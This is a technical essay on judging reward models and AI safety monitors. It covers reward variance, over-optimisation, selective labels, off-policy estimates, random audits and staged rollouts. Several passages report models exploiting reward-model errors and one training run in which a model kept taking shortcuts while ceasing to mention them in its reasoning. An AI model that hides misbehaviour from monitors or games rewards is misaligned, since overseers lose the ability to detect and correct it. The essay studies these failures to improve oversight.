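Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Like AUROC, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gaps between scores matter too. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the answers a particular policy is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy learns slowly, even if their order is perfect.

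An invented example shows why. A policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, whatever the prompt. It learns each prompt separately, from one of two reward models:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it ranks the good answer higher | 100% | 80% |
| Gap between its two scores | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Average first push towards good answers | 0.005 | 0.12 |
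| Good answers after long training, with λ = 0.05 | 60% | 80% |

The push is a quarter of the gap, and it is negative where the ranking is wrong. At first, B improves the policy 24 times as fast as A. A's gap is too small to overcome the penalty for leaving the original policy, so good answers under A level off at 60%. Without the penalty, they would eventually reach 100%, while B would train the policy to give the bad answer on a fifth of the prompts.

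Razin and colleagues prove a general version. If other factors stay the same, the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting V to an eighth doubles that minimum time. The bound applies to gains in the true quality of the answers as well as in the reward model's score.

They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it, while another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly improves it quickly. The inaccurate one works by scoring a single excellent answer far above all the others. The proof assumes exact calculations and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. Another theorem shows that the best reward model for one policy can be poor for another, because reward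 variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong public reward model, in place of human judgment, to supply the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so the choice of units did not cause the differences in variance.

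| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

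Training with the perfectly accurate reward model, which had small gaps between its scores, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, which included one built to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

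Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate reward model can be worse for short training runs, which most developers use.

Rare harms make the problem worse. If a perfect monitor scores harmful runs 1 and all others 0, the reward variance is π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of runs that are harmful. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the variance is about 0.0001, the same as for reward model A. Developers can get a stronger signal by training the agent on tasks that provoke the harm more often, although these tasks may not resemble those it gets in use.

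### How well benchmark scores predict the trained model

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it will be for choosing between finished answers much better than how useful it will be for training a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is always best for this use, which fits the earlier finding that a monitor can't break a run that has already finished.

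Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The weakest produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The exceptions were reward models built on a different line of language models from the policy, or trained on different prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. A team that picked the highest-scoring reward model could therefore end up with a worse policy. Malik and colleagues advise applying a good reward model's recipe to the team's own model and data.

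A benchmark that matches the intended use can better predict how well trained policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces CARB, which tests reward models on ten cultures. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on culture-specific tasks. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. In robotics, *Robometer* (2026) reports that, on the two tasks it examined, reward models with higher scores consistently produced more successful policies.

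Other evidence that benchmark scores predict training results is weaker than it looks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) says its scores faithfully predict how a reward model will affect the policy it trains. Their rank correlation with reinforcement learning results was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. But the published correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.37.

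To find out what accuracy fails to measure, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same policy separately with two reward models that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two models' scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse as training went on.

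A reward model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a person describes a presentation that went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of being kind. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a reason that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

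Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was right too. Across seven reward models, this stricter score had a much higher correlation with the quality of the trained policy than ordinary accuracy did. Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, as recalculating from the published scores of the other six shows:

| Correlation with the trained policy's quality, across three benchmarks | All seven reward models | Without RRM-32B |
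|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Accuracy with the right reason | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Ordinary accuracy was a fair guide to five or six similar models but failed on the one it was most important to avoid. Checking the reasons is still the better method here, but a single language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the others matched. A sound reason missing from its explanations could therefore count as wrong.

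One comparison comes close to showing that a reward model's higher benchmark score made the policy trained with it worse. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model for accuracy alone raised its score on one benchmark from 82.7% to 89.2%, while its scores on the other two stayed the same or rose slightly. The policy's average result fell from 58.1 to 57.6. That drop could easily be chance, but the large gain in accuracy brought no visible benefit.

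### When the score rises and quality falls

Training reinforces answers that score well, even when they do so because of the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. Few ordinary answers contain needless apologies, so the fault might barely affect the reward model's benchmark score. But a policy trained with that reward model can learn to add an apology to every answer.

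The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this reward over-optimisation, meaning that the reward model's score keeps improving while quality, measured in some other way, eventually falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the pattern in 2023 by scoring policies with a second, stronger reward model that was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises their result as a gap between the proxy and the true reward that grows predictably with the strength of the training. Developers can slow the process by retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments, but each round brings a smaller gain.

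### A penalty on written reasoning

An agent penalized only for its actions has to act differently to avoid the penalty, but if the penalty also depends on its written reasoning, rewording that reasoning may be enough. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained with this kind of penalty could keep cheating but stop writing about it.

Google found the same pattern in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

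During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although there was only one run of each kind.

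If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches 90% of the shortcuts it mentions and 20% of the others. These catch rates are invented, but the rest follows from Google's figures:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
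| Caught by the monitor | 82 | 81 |
| Missed by the monitor | 18 | 45 |

The monitor raises almost as many correct alerts as before, but it misses two and a half times as many shortcuts. Its catch rate falls from 82% to 65%, even though it still detects each kind of shortcut equally well. A team that tracked the words instead would have seen a 61% improvement.

A catch rate measured before training is a poor guide to the monitor's performance afterwards, because a penalty based on the monitor's verdicts leaves the misbehaviour it misses unpunished, so training tends to favour that misbehaviour. Test sets also become outdated when developers replace an agent for other reasons, but those changes don't particularly tend to favour what the monitor misses. A better monitor leaves fewer kinds of misbehaviour to exploit, but its score doesn't measure how easily the agent will learn the kinds it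 still misses.

### The case for training on the verdicts

Training can still be the better use of a monitor. It can prevent a harmful action instead of stopping it halfway, which avoids the disruption of an interruption. The improvement also remains when the agent runs without a monitor. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the best reward model raised the policy's average result from 53.9 to 61.7.

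As with the data leaks that stopped instead of moving, less harm can get through even when the catch rate falls. Suppose an agent would do 100 harmful things, and a monitor that blocks harmful actions catches 90 of them, so ten get through. If training on its verdicts removes 95 of the 100, at most five can get through, even if the monitor catches none of them. If training removes only 80, the monitor has to catch at least half of the remaining 20 to do as well as before. In general, training is sure to reduce the harm that gets through if it removes a larger share of harmful actions than the monitor used to catch.

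The monitor used in training can't measure how much harm the training removed, because its flags become rarer whether the agent has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid detection.

### Keeping one monitor out of training

A common remedy is to train on one monitor and measure the result with another whose verdicts never influence the agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an equivalent for reward models, which measures over-optimisation by the gap between the trained-on score and a held-out model's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends also checking the final system against held-out human judgments. Google follows the same principle by not basing its penalties on written reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why.

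A held-out monitor helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the monitor used in training. Shared mistakes weaken this check, as they weaken layered monitors, and training tends to make them more common because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the training monitor misses.

The second measure also has to cover the right failure. *CriticHack* (2026) studies simulated robots trained on a visual reward model. Their success rate rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. The researchers measured both from the simulator's records, independently of the reward. An overall success rate would not have revealed the problem, even if it had been kept out of training.

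A team that holds a monitor out of training also gives up a signal that might have made the agent safer. Using that signal is most tempting when the monitor raises an alarm. The team can respond by finding and fixing the cause, such as a task that rewards cheating. But if it only changes some settings and retrains until the alarm stops, it is selecting agents that pass the monitor. Suppose a badly behaved agent has a 20% chance of passing. If ten independent attempts all produce badly behaved agents, there is an 89% chance that at least one passes, even though the monitor's verdicts were never part of the reward.

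## How a monitor hides the evidence needed to judge it

To judge a monitor in use, a team needs to know how many harms it misses and how many of its blocks are unnecessary. The monitor's decisions hide much of the evidence for both. When it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether that action would have done harm. When it doesn't flag an action, the action goes ahead, but usually nobody checks the outcome.

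Reviewers can examine what an unflagged action did, but a blocked action has no outcome. The team has to predict what it would have done, reproduce it in an isolated copy of the system, or let some similar actions run.

### Bail, loans and selective labels

Courts and lenders have long had to work with missing outcomes. A judge must release a defendant to learn whether they will come back for trial, and a lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this problem in 2017. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, child welfare, content moderation and financial auditing.

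In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment records showed which was right when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused. But when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no repayment record to check.

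Selective labels also change what a model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county records whether a child was placed outside the home within two years, but only for the reports that workers investigated. A model trained on those records learns from children whom a worker already considered at risk, and has to extrapolate to everyone else.

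*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo, which make it possible to measure how far such records can mislead. Of 39,579 loans that Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39% went bad. It also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad.

Selection can't explain that whole difference. Monedo accepted about 69% of the other applications in the data, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. The random sample must also differ in some other way, such as coming from a different period.

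Kozodoi and colleagues then used the random sample to test several ways of estimating a scoring model's AUROC. Estimates from accepted loans alone had a typical error of 0.12. Giving more weight to the accepted loans that most resembled the whole population did no better, with an error of 0.13. Their own method assigns likely outcomes to the rejected applicants, repeats this many times and averages the resulting scores. It cut the error to 0.01 but needs a reasonable prior estimate of each rejected applicant's risk.

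### How misses disappear from the catch rate

An AI monitor's team knows less than a lender, who at least learns the outcome of every loan it made. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 100 of those are harmful. Customers later report four harmful actions that the monitor missed. From these records, the company would estimate that the monitor caught 100 of 104 harmful actions, or 96%. If the monitor actually missed 200, it caught 100 of 300, or 33%.

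The measured catch rate can improve as oversight gets worse. If the company made it harder for customers to complain, it might never receive the four reports, and the measured rate would rise to 100%.

The same gap can distort the choice of a replacement. Suppose the team builds its benchmark from the 100 harms that the old monitor flagged and reviewers confirmed. A new monitor catches 80 of these, along with 100 of the 200 that the old one missed:

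| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on the benchmark | 100% | 80% |
| Catch rate on all 300 harms | 33% | 60% |

The old monitor gets a perfect score because the benchmark contains only harms it caught. A team that used this score to choose between the two monitors would keep the worse one.

### Estimating a new monitor's results from old logs

Statisticians have developed methods for estimating how a new decision rule would do from data logged under another rule, which is called off-policy evaluation. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out the main ones. For a monitor that allows or blocks actions, each entry k in the log needs four things:

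| Symbol | What the log records |
|---|---|
| xₖ | What the monitor read |
| aₖ | Its decision, to allow or to block |
| μ(aₖ given xₖ) | The probability with which the old rule made that decision |
| rₖ | The outcome, here 1 for harm and 0 for no harm |

Let ν(aₖ given xₖ) be the probability that the new rule would have made the same decision. The inverse propensity estimate of the harm rate under the new rule is

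V̂ = (1/n) Σₖ wₖ · rₖ, where wₖ = ν(aₖ given xₖ) / μ(aₖ given xₖ).

The weight wₖ corrects for how often each decision appears in the log. If the old rule allowed a kind of action one time in ten and the new rule would always allow it, each allowed action of that kind counts ten times.

Suppose the old rule allows each of 1,000 actions with a probability of 10%, and 5% of the actions would do harm. The new rule would allow them all, so the true number of harms under it is 50. By chance, the old rule allows 120 actions instead of the expected 100, and six of these do harm. The inverse propensity estimate is 6 × 10, or 60. The blocked actions get a weight of zero because the new rule would never block them.

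The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction of each outcome and uses the log to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σₖ { r̂(xₖ, ν) + wₖ · [rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ)] }.

Here r̂(xₖ, aₖ) is the predicted outcome of the logged decision, and r̂(xₖ, ν) is the predicted outcome under the new rule. If a model predicts that 4% of allowed actions cause harm, the starting estimate for the 1,000 actions is 40 harms. The model would predict 4.8 harms from the 120 allowed actions, but they caused six, so the correction is 10 × (6 − 4.8) = 12. The corrected estimate is 52, much closer to 50 than the simple estimate was.

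The name means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. Bad predictions can still make a single estimate worse. If the model had predicted 20%, the estimate from the same log would have been 200 − 180, or 20 harms.

Both weighted methods need overlap, which means that the old rule must sometimes have taken any action the new rule would take. If the old rule never allowed a certain kind of action, μ is zero and no weight can make up for the missing cases. Both methods also need the right probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a judge, who may react to things that no file records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses this difficulty. The probabilities are easier to estimate for an automated monitor, because a team can log exactly what the monitor read and any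 random choice it made.

### Why long runs use up the data

An agent's run contains many decisions, and the weights multiply. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H,

where H is the number of steps. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of estimates based on such products easily grows exponentially with the length of the run.

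Suppose the old system blocks each step at random with a probability of 10%, and the new one would allow every step. Only runs without a block count towards the estimate. About one in 194 runs of 50 steps qualifies, and it gets a weight of 194. Only about one in 1.4 billion runs of 200 steps qualifies. If the old system blocked only 1% of steps, 13% of the 200-step runs would still count, so a lower rate of random blocking leaves far more long runs usable.

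Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to this setting by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the end. With good predictions, this reduces the variance from the choice of actions, but it doesn't remove the variance from chance events in the environment. They prove that in some settings no unbiased estimator can do better. Choosing a monitor at random once per run, as in a live trial, avoids multiplying weights across steps. With two equally likely monitors, each run has a weight of 2, however long it is.

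### What two fixed cutoffs leave unknown

Most monitors use a fixed cutoff and make no random choices. An action with a given score is always blocked or always allowed, so μ is either 0 or 1. Wherever the old and new monitors disagree, the old one never made the decision that the new one would make, and there is no overlap. What a team can still recover depends on the direction of the disagreement:

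| Old monitor | New monitor | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | Nothing that affects the comparison |
| Blocks | Blocks | Nothing that affects the comparison |
| Allows | Blocks | How the agent would have reacted to the block |
| Blocks | Allows | Whether the action would have done harm |

In the third row, a team can check whether the action did harm and assume that a block would have prevented it. This is enough to count direct harms, but not to find out whether the block would have broken a good run. The fourth row has the same problem as the lender's rejected applicants.

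Suppose the old monitor blocks 1,000 actions a day, and a new one would block 700 of these and 300 others. Reviewers check the 300 others and find 40 harms, which the new monitor would have prevented. The 300 actions that only the old monitor blocks could contain from zero to 300 harms. So replacing the old monitor could lead to anywhere from 40 fewer harms a day to 260 more. D'Amour explains that the width of such a range depends on the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept, so a larger log doesn't narrow it.

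Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, formalise this by splitting the new rule's value into a part with overlap, which can be estimated from the log, and a part without, which can only be bounded. They narrow the bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. To continue the example, suppose that among actions the new monitor would allow, 6% of those just below the old cutoff are harmful, and the harmful share changes by at most two percentage points for each 0.01 of the old monitor's score. If the 300 blocked actions all score about 0.05 above the cutoff, at most 16% of them, or 48, would do harm. The range shrinks to between 40 fewer harms and eight more.

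The data can't confirm the two-point limit, because the limit concerns actions that never ran. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit to see how the conclusion changes. Here the new monitor is sure to let through fewer harms if the harmful share rises by less than about 1.5 points per 0.01 of score. A team might be able to judge whether so small a rise is plausible.

*DOLCE* (2025) describes another option, which is to evaluate a modified rule that only makes decisions the old rule sometimes made. The resulting estimate is more reliable, but it applies to the modified rule rather than the one originally proposed. Using a doubly robust estimator on the original proposal anyway can be less accurate than making no correction. On Monedo's data, one version misjudged the share of accepted loans that would go bad by about 12 percentage points, compared with under four for estimates that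 ignored the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from thousands of features and to the changes they had to make to apply the method to loans.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating experts' decisions as correct wherever experts almost always agree. If call workers dismiss a certain kind of report at least 95% of the time, the model is trained to treat that kind as low-risk. This may be reasonable for training, but it doesn't work for judging a monitor, because a fixed monitor always makes the same decision on the same input. A team that applied the rule to the monitor's own decisions would count every block as correct.

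Reviewers can often judge an AI agent's blocked action by reading it. They don't need to run a command that deletes a customer database to know what it would do. When the effect is less obvious, the team may be able to run the action in an isolated copy of the system, an option a lender doesn't have when it rejects an applicant. But the copy may lack the live data or the other people whose reactions determine whether the action does harm.

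The remaining way to get overlap is to let some actions run that the monitor would otherwise block. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) describes earlier work by Kilbertus and others showing that a fixed cutoff can lock later rules into poor decisions, whereas occasionally accepting cases at random lets those rules improve. Wei studied a simpler case in which all applicants look alike. In that case, a decision maker who cares only about the long-run average should always keep accepting some applicants, while one who values early results more should stop once the results look bad enough.

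Collecting that information causes some harm. About 1,300 of the loans that Monedo approved at random went bad. If a monitor blocks 1,000 actions a day and 10% of them would do harm, letting a random 1% of the blocked actions run means about one more harmful action a day. That may be acceptable for badly formatted files, but not for payments to the wrong person.

### Auditing the actions that nobody flagged

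Finding missed harms is less dangerous, because the unflagged actions have already run. In a random audit, reviewers check cases chosen at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. At the company whose monitor flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 actions, reviewers check a random 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 actions, and find two harms. Each represents 100 missed harms, as in the inverse propensity estimate, so the monitor missed about 200.

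A count of two is so small that chance could easily have made it zero or five. The standard 95% interval for that count runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the number of missed harms between about 24 and 720. With 100 harms caught, the catch rate could be from 12% to 81%. Even so, the audit rules out the 96% in the company's records.

Even an audit that finds no harms can't rule out hundreds of missed ones. If 9,990 checks find none, the 95% upper limit is about three expected harms in a sample of that size, or about 300 missed harms in all.

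Checking more actions narrows the interval. If the harms turn up at the same rate, the results would be:

| Share of unflagged actions checked | Actions checked | Harms found | 95% interval for missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 2 | 24 to 720 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 10 | 96 to 370 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 20 | 120 to 310 |

The company could also check 1% every day for 30 days. If it found 60 harms, it would estimate 200 misses a day, with an interval of about 150 to 260. This estimate assumes that neither the agent nor its work changed during the month, and the company could not use it to learn about one bad day.

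Concentrating checks on the most suspicious unflagged actions finds more of the missed harms. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed harms are among the 10,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores, and the company splits about the same number of checks evenly between this group and the other 989,000, 5,000 each. It would find about 75 harms in the high-scoring group instead of two overall, giving engineers far more examples to learn from. It would also know that the monitor missed at least about 125 harms.

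The upper limit, however, would rise to roughly 900. The 5,000 checks of low-scoring actions would probably find nothing, but about 700 harms could still be among those actions. A monitor's most serious blind spots may be harms that it scores very low, so checking only the highest-scoring actions could miss them entirely. To estimate the total, a team also needs to check low-scoring actions at random and record each action's chance of being checked, so that it can weight the results.

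Choosing between two monitors takes much less checking than measuring how well either one works, because harms that both miss don't affect the comparison. If a shadow run shows that the new monitor would flag 300 actions that the old one doesn't, reviewers can check all 300. If the old monitor refers its flags to people and doesn't block anything automatically, reviewers can also look up the outcomes of the flags that the new monitor would drop. After a few hundred checks, they would know which monitor flags more harms, but not how many harms both miss.

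These intervals account only for chance in the choice of which actions to review, and they assume that every verdict is right. A reviewer who wrongly judged one harmless action in 5,000 to be harmful would report about two harms in a sample that contained none. A second reviewer can easily check the two reported cases, but finding harms that the first reviewer missed means repeating the audit. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that people care about from the label that stands in for it. For example, a file transfer may look legitimate to an auditor but turn out months later to have been a leak.

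### Retraining on what the old model allowed

A biased record does further damage when developers train the next model on it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how severe the damage can be, using an example with only two kinds of loan applicant. Kind A makes up 90% of applicants and kind B makes up 10%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single non-negative weight, θ. It scores A at −θ and B at θ, and accepts anyone who scores at least zero.

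If the lender could see every outcome, the best weight would be zero. The model would then give everyone a 50% chance of repaying and accept them all. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only B. All the loans it observes are repaid, and the way to predict that most confidently is to raise θ as far as possible. With an illustrative maximum of 3, the results are:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 3 |
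|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that A repays | 50% | 5% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 100% | 10% |
| Average loss on observed cases | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Average loss on everyone | 0.69 | 2.75 |

Here the model with the better measured score is much worse, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The example depends on a very restricted model, which can't give both kinds a high chance of repaying. But a team could have the same problem if it retrained a monitor only on the actions the monitor allowed. The monitor could become more and more certain that some harmless actions are harmful, because it always blocks them and so never trains on them.

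Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to train on the real outcomes of accepted cases and on a pessimistic assumption about the rejected ones. Suppose the chance that a rejected applicant repays lies somewhere between l and u. The worst-case loss is then the larger of the values of

(1 − c) · (loss if the applicant defaults) + c · (loss if the applicant repays)

at c = l and c = u. Checking the two ends is enough because the expression is a straight line in c. This penalises confident predictions about cases that nobody has observed. Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth formula that is always slightly higher than this maximum, which makes training easier.

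They prove that, under the earlier conditions for convergence, repeated retraining with this loss keeps the model within a fixed distance of the stable model that full information would give. The distance shrinks as the lender accepts more people or narrows the intervals. They don't prove that the retraining converges, and a small distance between models can still mean a large difference in decisions. In the two-kind example, if the lender knows nothing about A's chances, their smooth loss leads to a weight of about 0.1. The model then gives A a 47% chance of repaying, close to the 50% it would give with full information. But A's score is below zero, so the lender still rejects 90% of applicants.

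To narrow the intervals, Valdrighi and colleagues make the same kind of assumption as Khan and colleagues, that the chance of repaying changes only gradually between similar applicants. They tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average width of the intervals fell to 0.08, and the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible. A doubly robust method, which requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, performed very poorly. A fixed cutoff makes the true probabilities of acceptance 0 or 1, so the researchers had to use the model's own predictions instead.

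The method still needs a limit on how quickly the chance of repaying can change. Accepted cases alone can't provide that limit, but random acceptances can help estimate it. In the simulation, the true limit was 0.15. A cautious estimate averaged 0.46 with 200 random acceptances and 0.21 with 10,000. With 2,000, the estimate was 0.29, and using it raised the model's loss by only 0.001. This is encouraging for small random samples, but the simulated applicants had only two features, a credit score and a racial group, and an agent's actions vary in far more ways.

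### When the response depends on the monitor

All these methods treat the monitor's decision as the only thing that changes. Dudík and colleagues assume that the same decision in the same situation always leads to the same distribution of outcomes. D'Amour states two related conditions: how someone reached a decision doesn't affect its outcome, and neither do decisions about other cases. These assumptions may come close to holding in bail and lending, but they often won't for AI agents and their reviewers.

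In the earlier example, the reviewer starts to tire after 50 flags a day. The reviewer found all six harms among the old monitor's 50 flags, so an estimate from the old logs would predict that the reviewer would also find all eight among the new monitor's 150 flags. The true figure was between four and five. Perfect overlap and complete labels would not correct the estimate, because the reviewer never had 150 flags to read in a day when the old logs were recorded.

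Logs of the old monitor's blocks likewise show how the agent reacted to that monitor's messages and rate of interruption, but not whether it would drop a correct answer after a different warning, or try file uploads once a new monitor blocked most of its emails. Randomising a few individual decisions reveals their effects while everything else stays the same, but it can't reveal how reviewers would cope with a full day of the new monitor's flags, or what an agent would do if the new monitor checked every step of its run.

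## How to test a monitor as part of the whole system

To find out how reviewers and agents respond to a new monitor, a team has to let the monitor act. The team can do this in stages, starting with tests in which a bad monitor does no damage and giving the monitor control of real work only after it has passed them.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
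| Replay | Scores both monitors on recorded cases | Misses on known kinds of harm, a bad cutoff | Any reaction to a verdict |
| Paired runs | Runs the agent on the same tasks with each monitor | Whether interruptions rescue runs or break them | Very rare harms, tired reviewers, new habits among users |
| Shadow run | Scores live traffic without acting on the verdicts | Number of flags, faulty inputs, gaps in coverage | What follows a block |
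| Randomised rollout | Lets chance decide which monitor controls which work | Net effect on harm and on useful work during the trial | Very rare harms, slow adaptation |
| Continuing checks | Audits cases, plants test cases, repeats earlier tests | Faults and changes that arrive later | Harms that nobody recognises as harms |

### Deciding in advance what counts as better

Before the first test, the team should write down which outcome matters, what the new monitor would replace and how much useful work it is willing to lose. Otherwise the team can wait for the results and pick whichever measure favours the monitor it already prefers.

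The outcome should be a harm to somebody, such as the loss of files a user wanted to keep, and the team should measure it without relying on either monitor's verdicts. In OSGuard's live tasks, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used a program that inspected the computer afterwards. It checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether the agent had left alone the files, permissions and settings it had no reason to change.

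A test should compare the monitor with whatever people would otherwise use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in place of the user. The monitor missed 17% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic considers it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all approvals, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully.

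The team also needs to set a number for how much lost work it will accept. Suppose agents complete 70% of their tasks and the team will accept a drop of up to one percentage point. If agents actually complete tasks at the same rate under both monitors, the test needs about 33,000 runs per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop.

For a monitor that only gives advice, the team can weigh benefits and losses in working time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews code at OpenAI. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

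P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct comment saves two hours, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a wrong comment wastes another 20 minutes, then a comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. Developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, so the team chose to have the reviewer find somewhat fewer bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

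### Replaying cases through the whole pipeline

Replay is quick, and it can eliminate a monitor that misses known harms at the cutoff the team will use. The cases should pass through every step of the live system, because a classifier can't catch an action that never reaches it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of auto mode that counted 142 actions exceeding the agent's authority. The published rates imply this breakdown:

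| | Excessive actions | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 |
| Never reached it | 51 | 0 | 51 |

Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without a classifier check, which probably explains most of the 51. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the excessive actions. The testers set out to make the cases hard, so the overall miss rate of 81% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

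Later steps can also miss harms that an earlier step flagged. In Anthropic's own test, a fast first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the overall miss rate to 17%. The set had only 52 dangerous actions, so the 95% interval for that miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. It included only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

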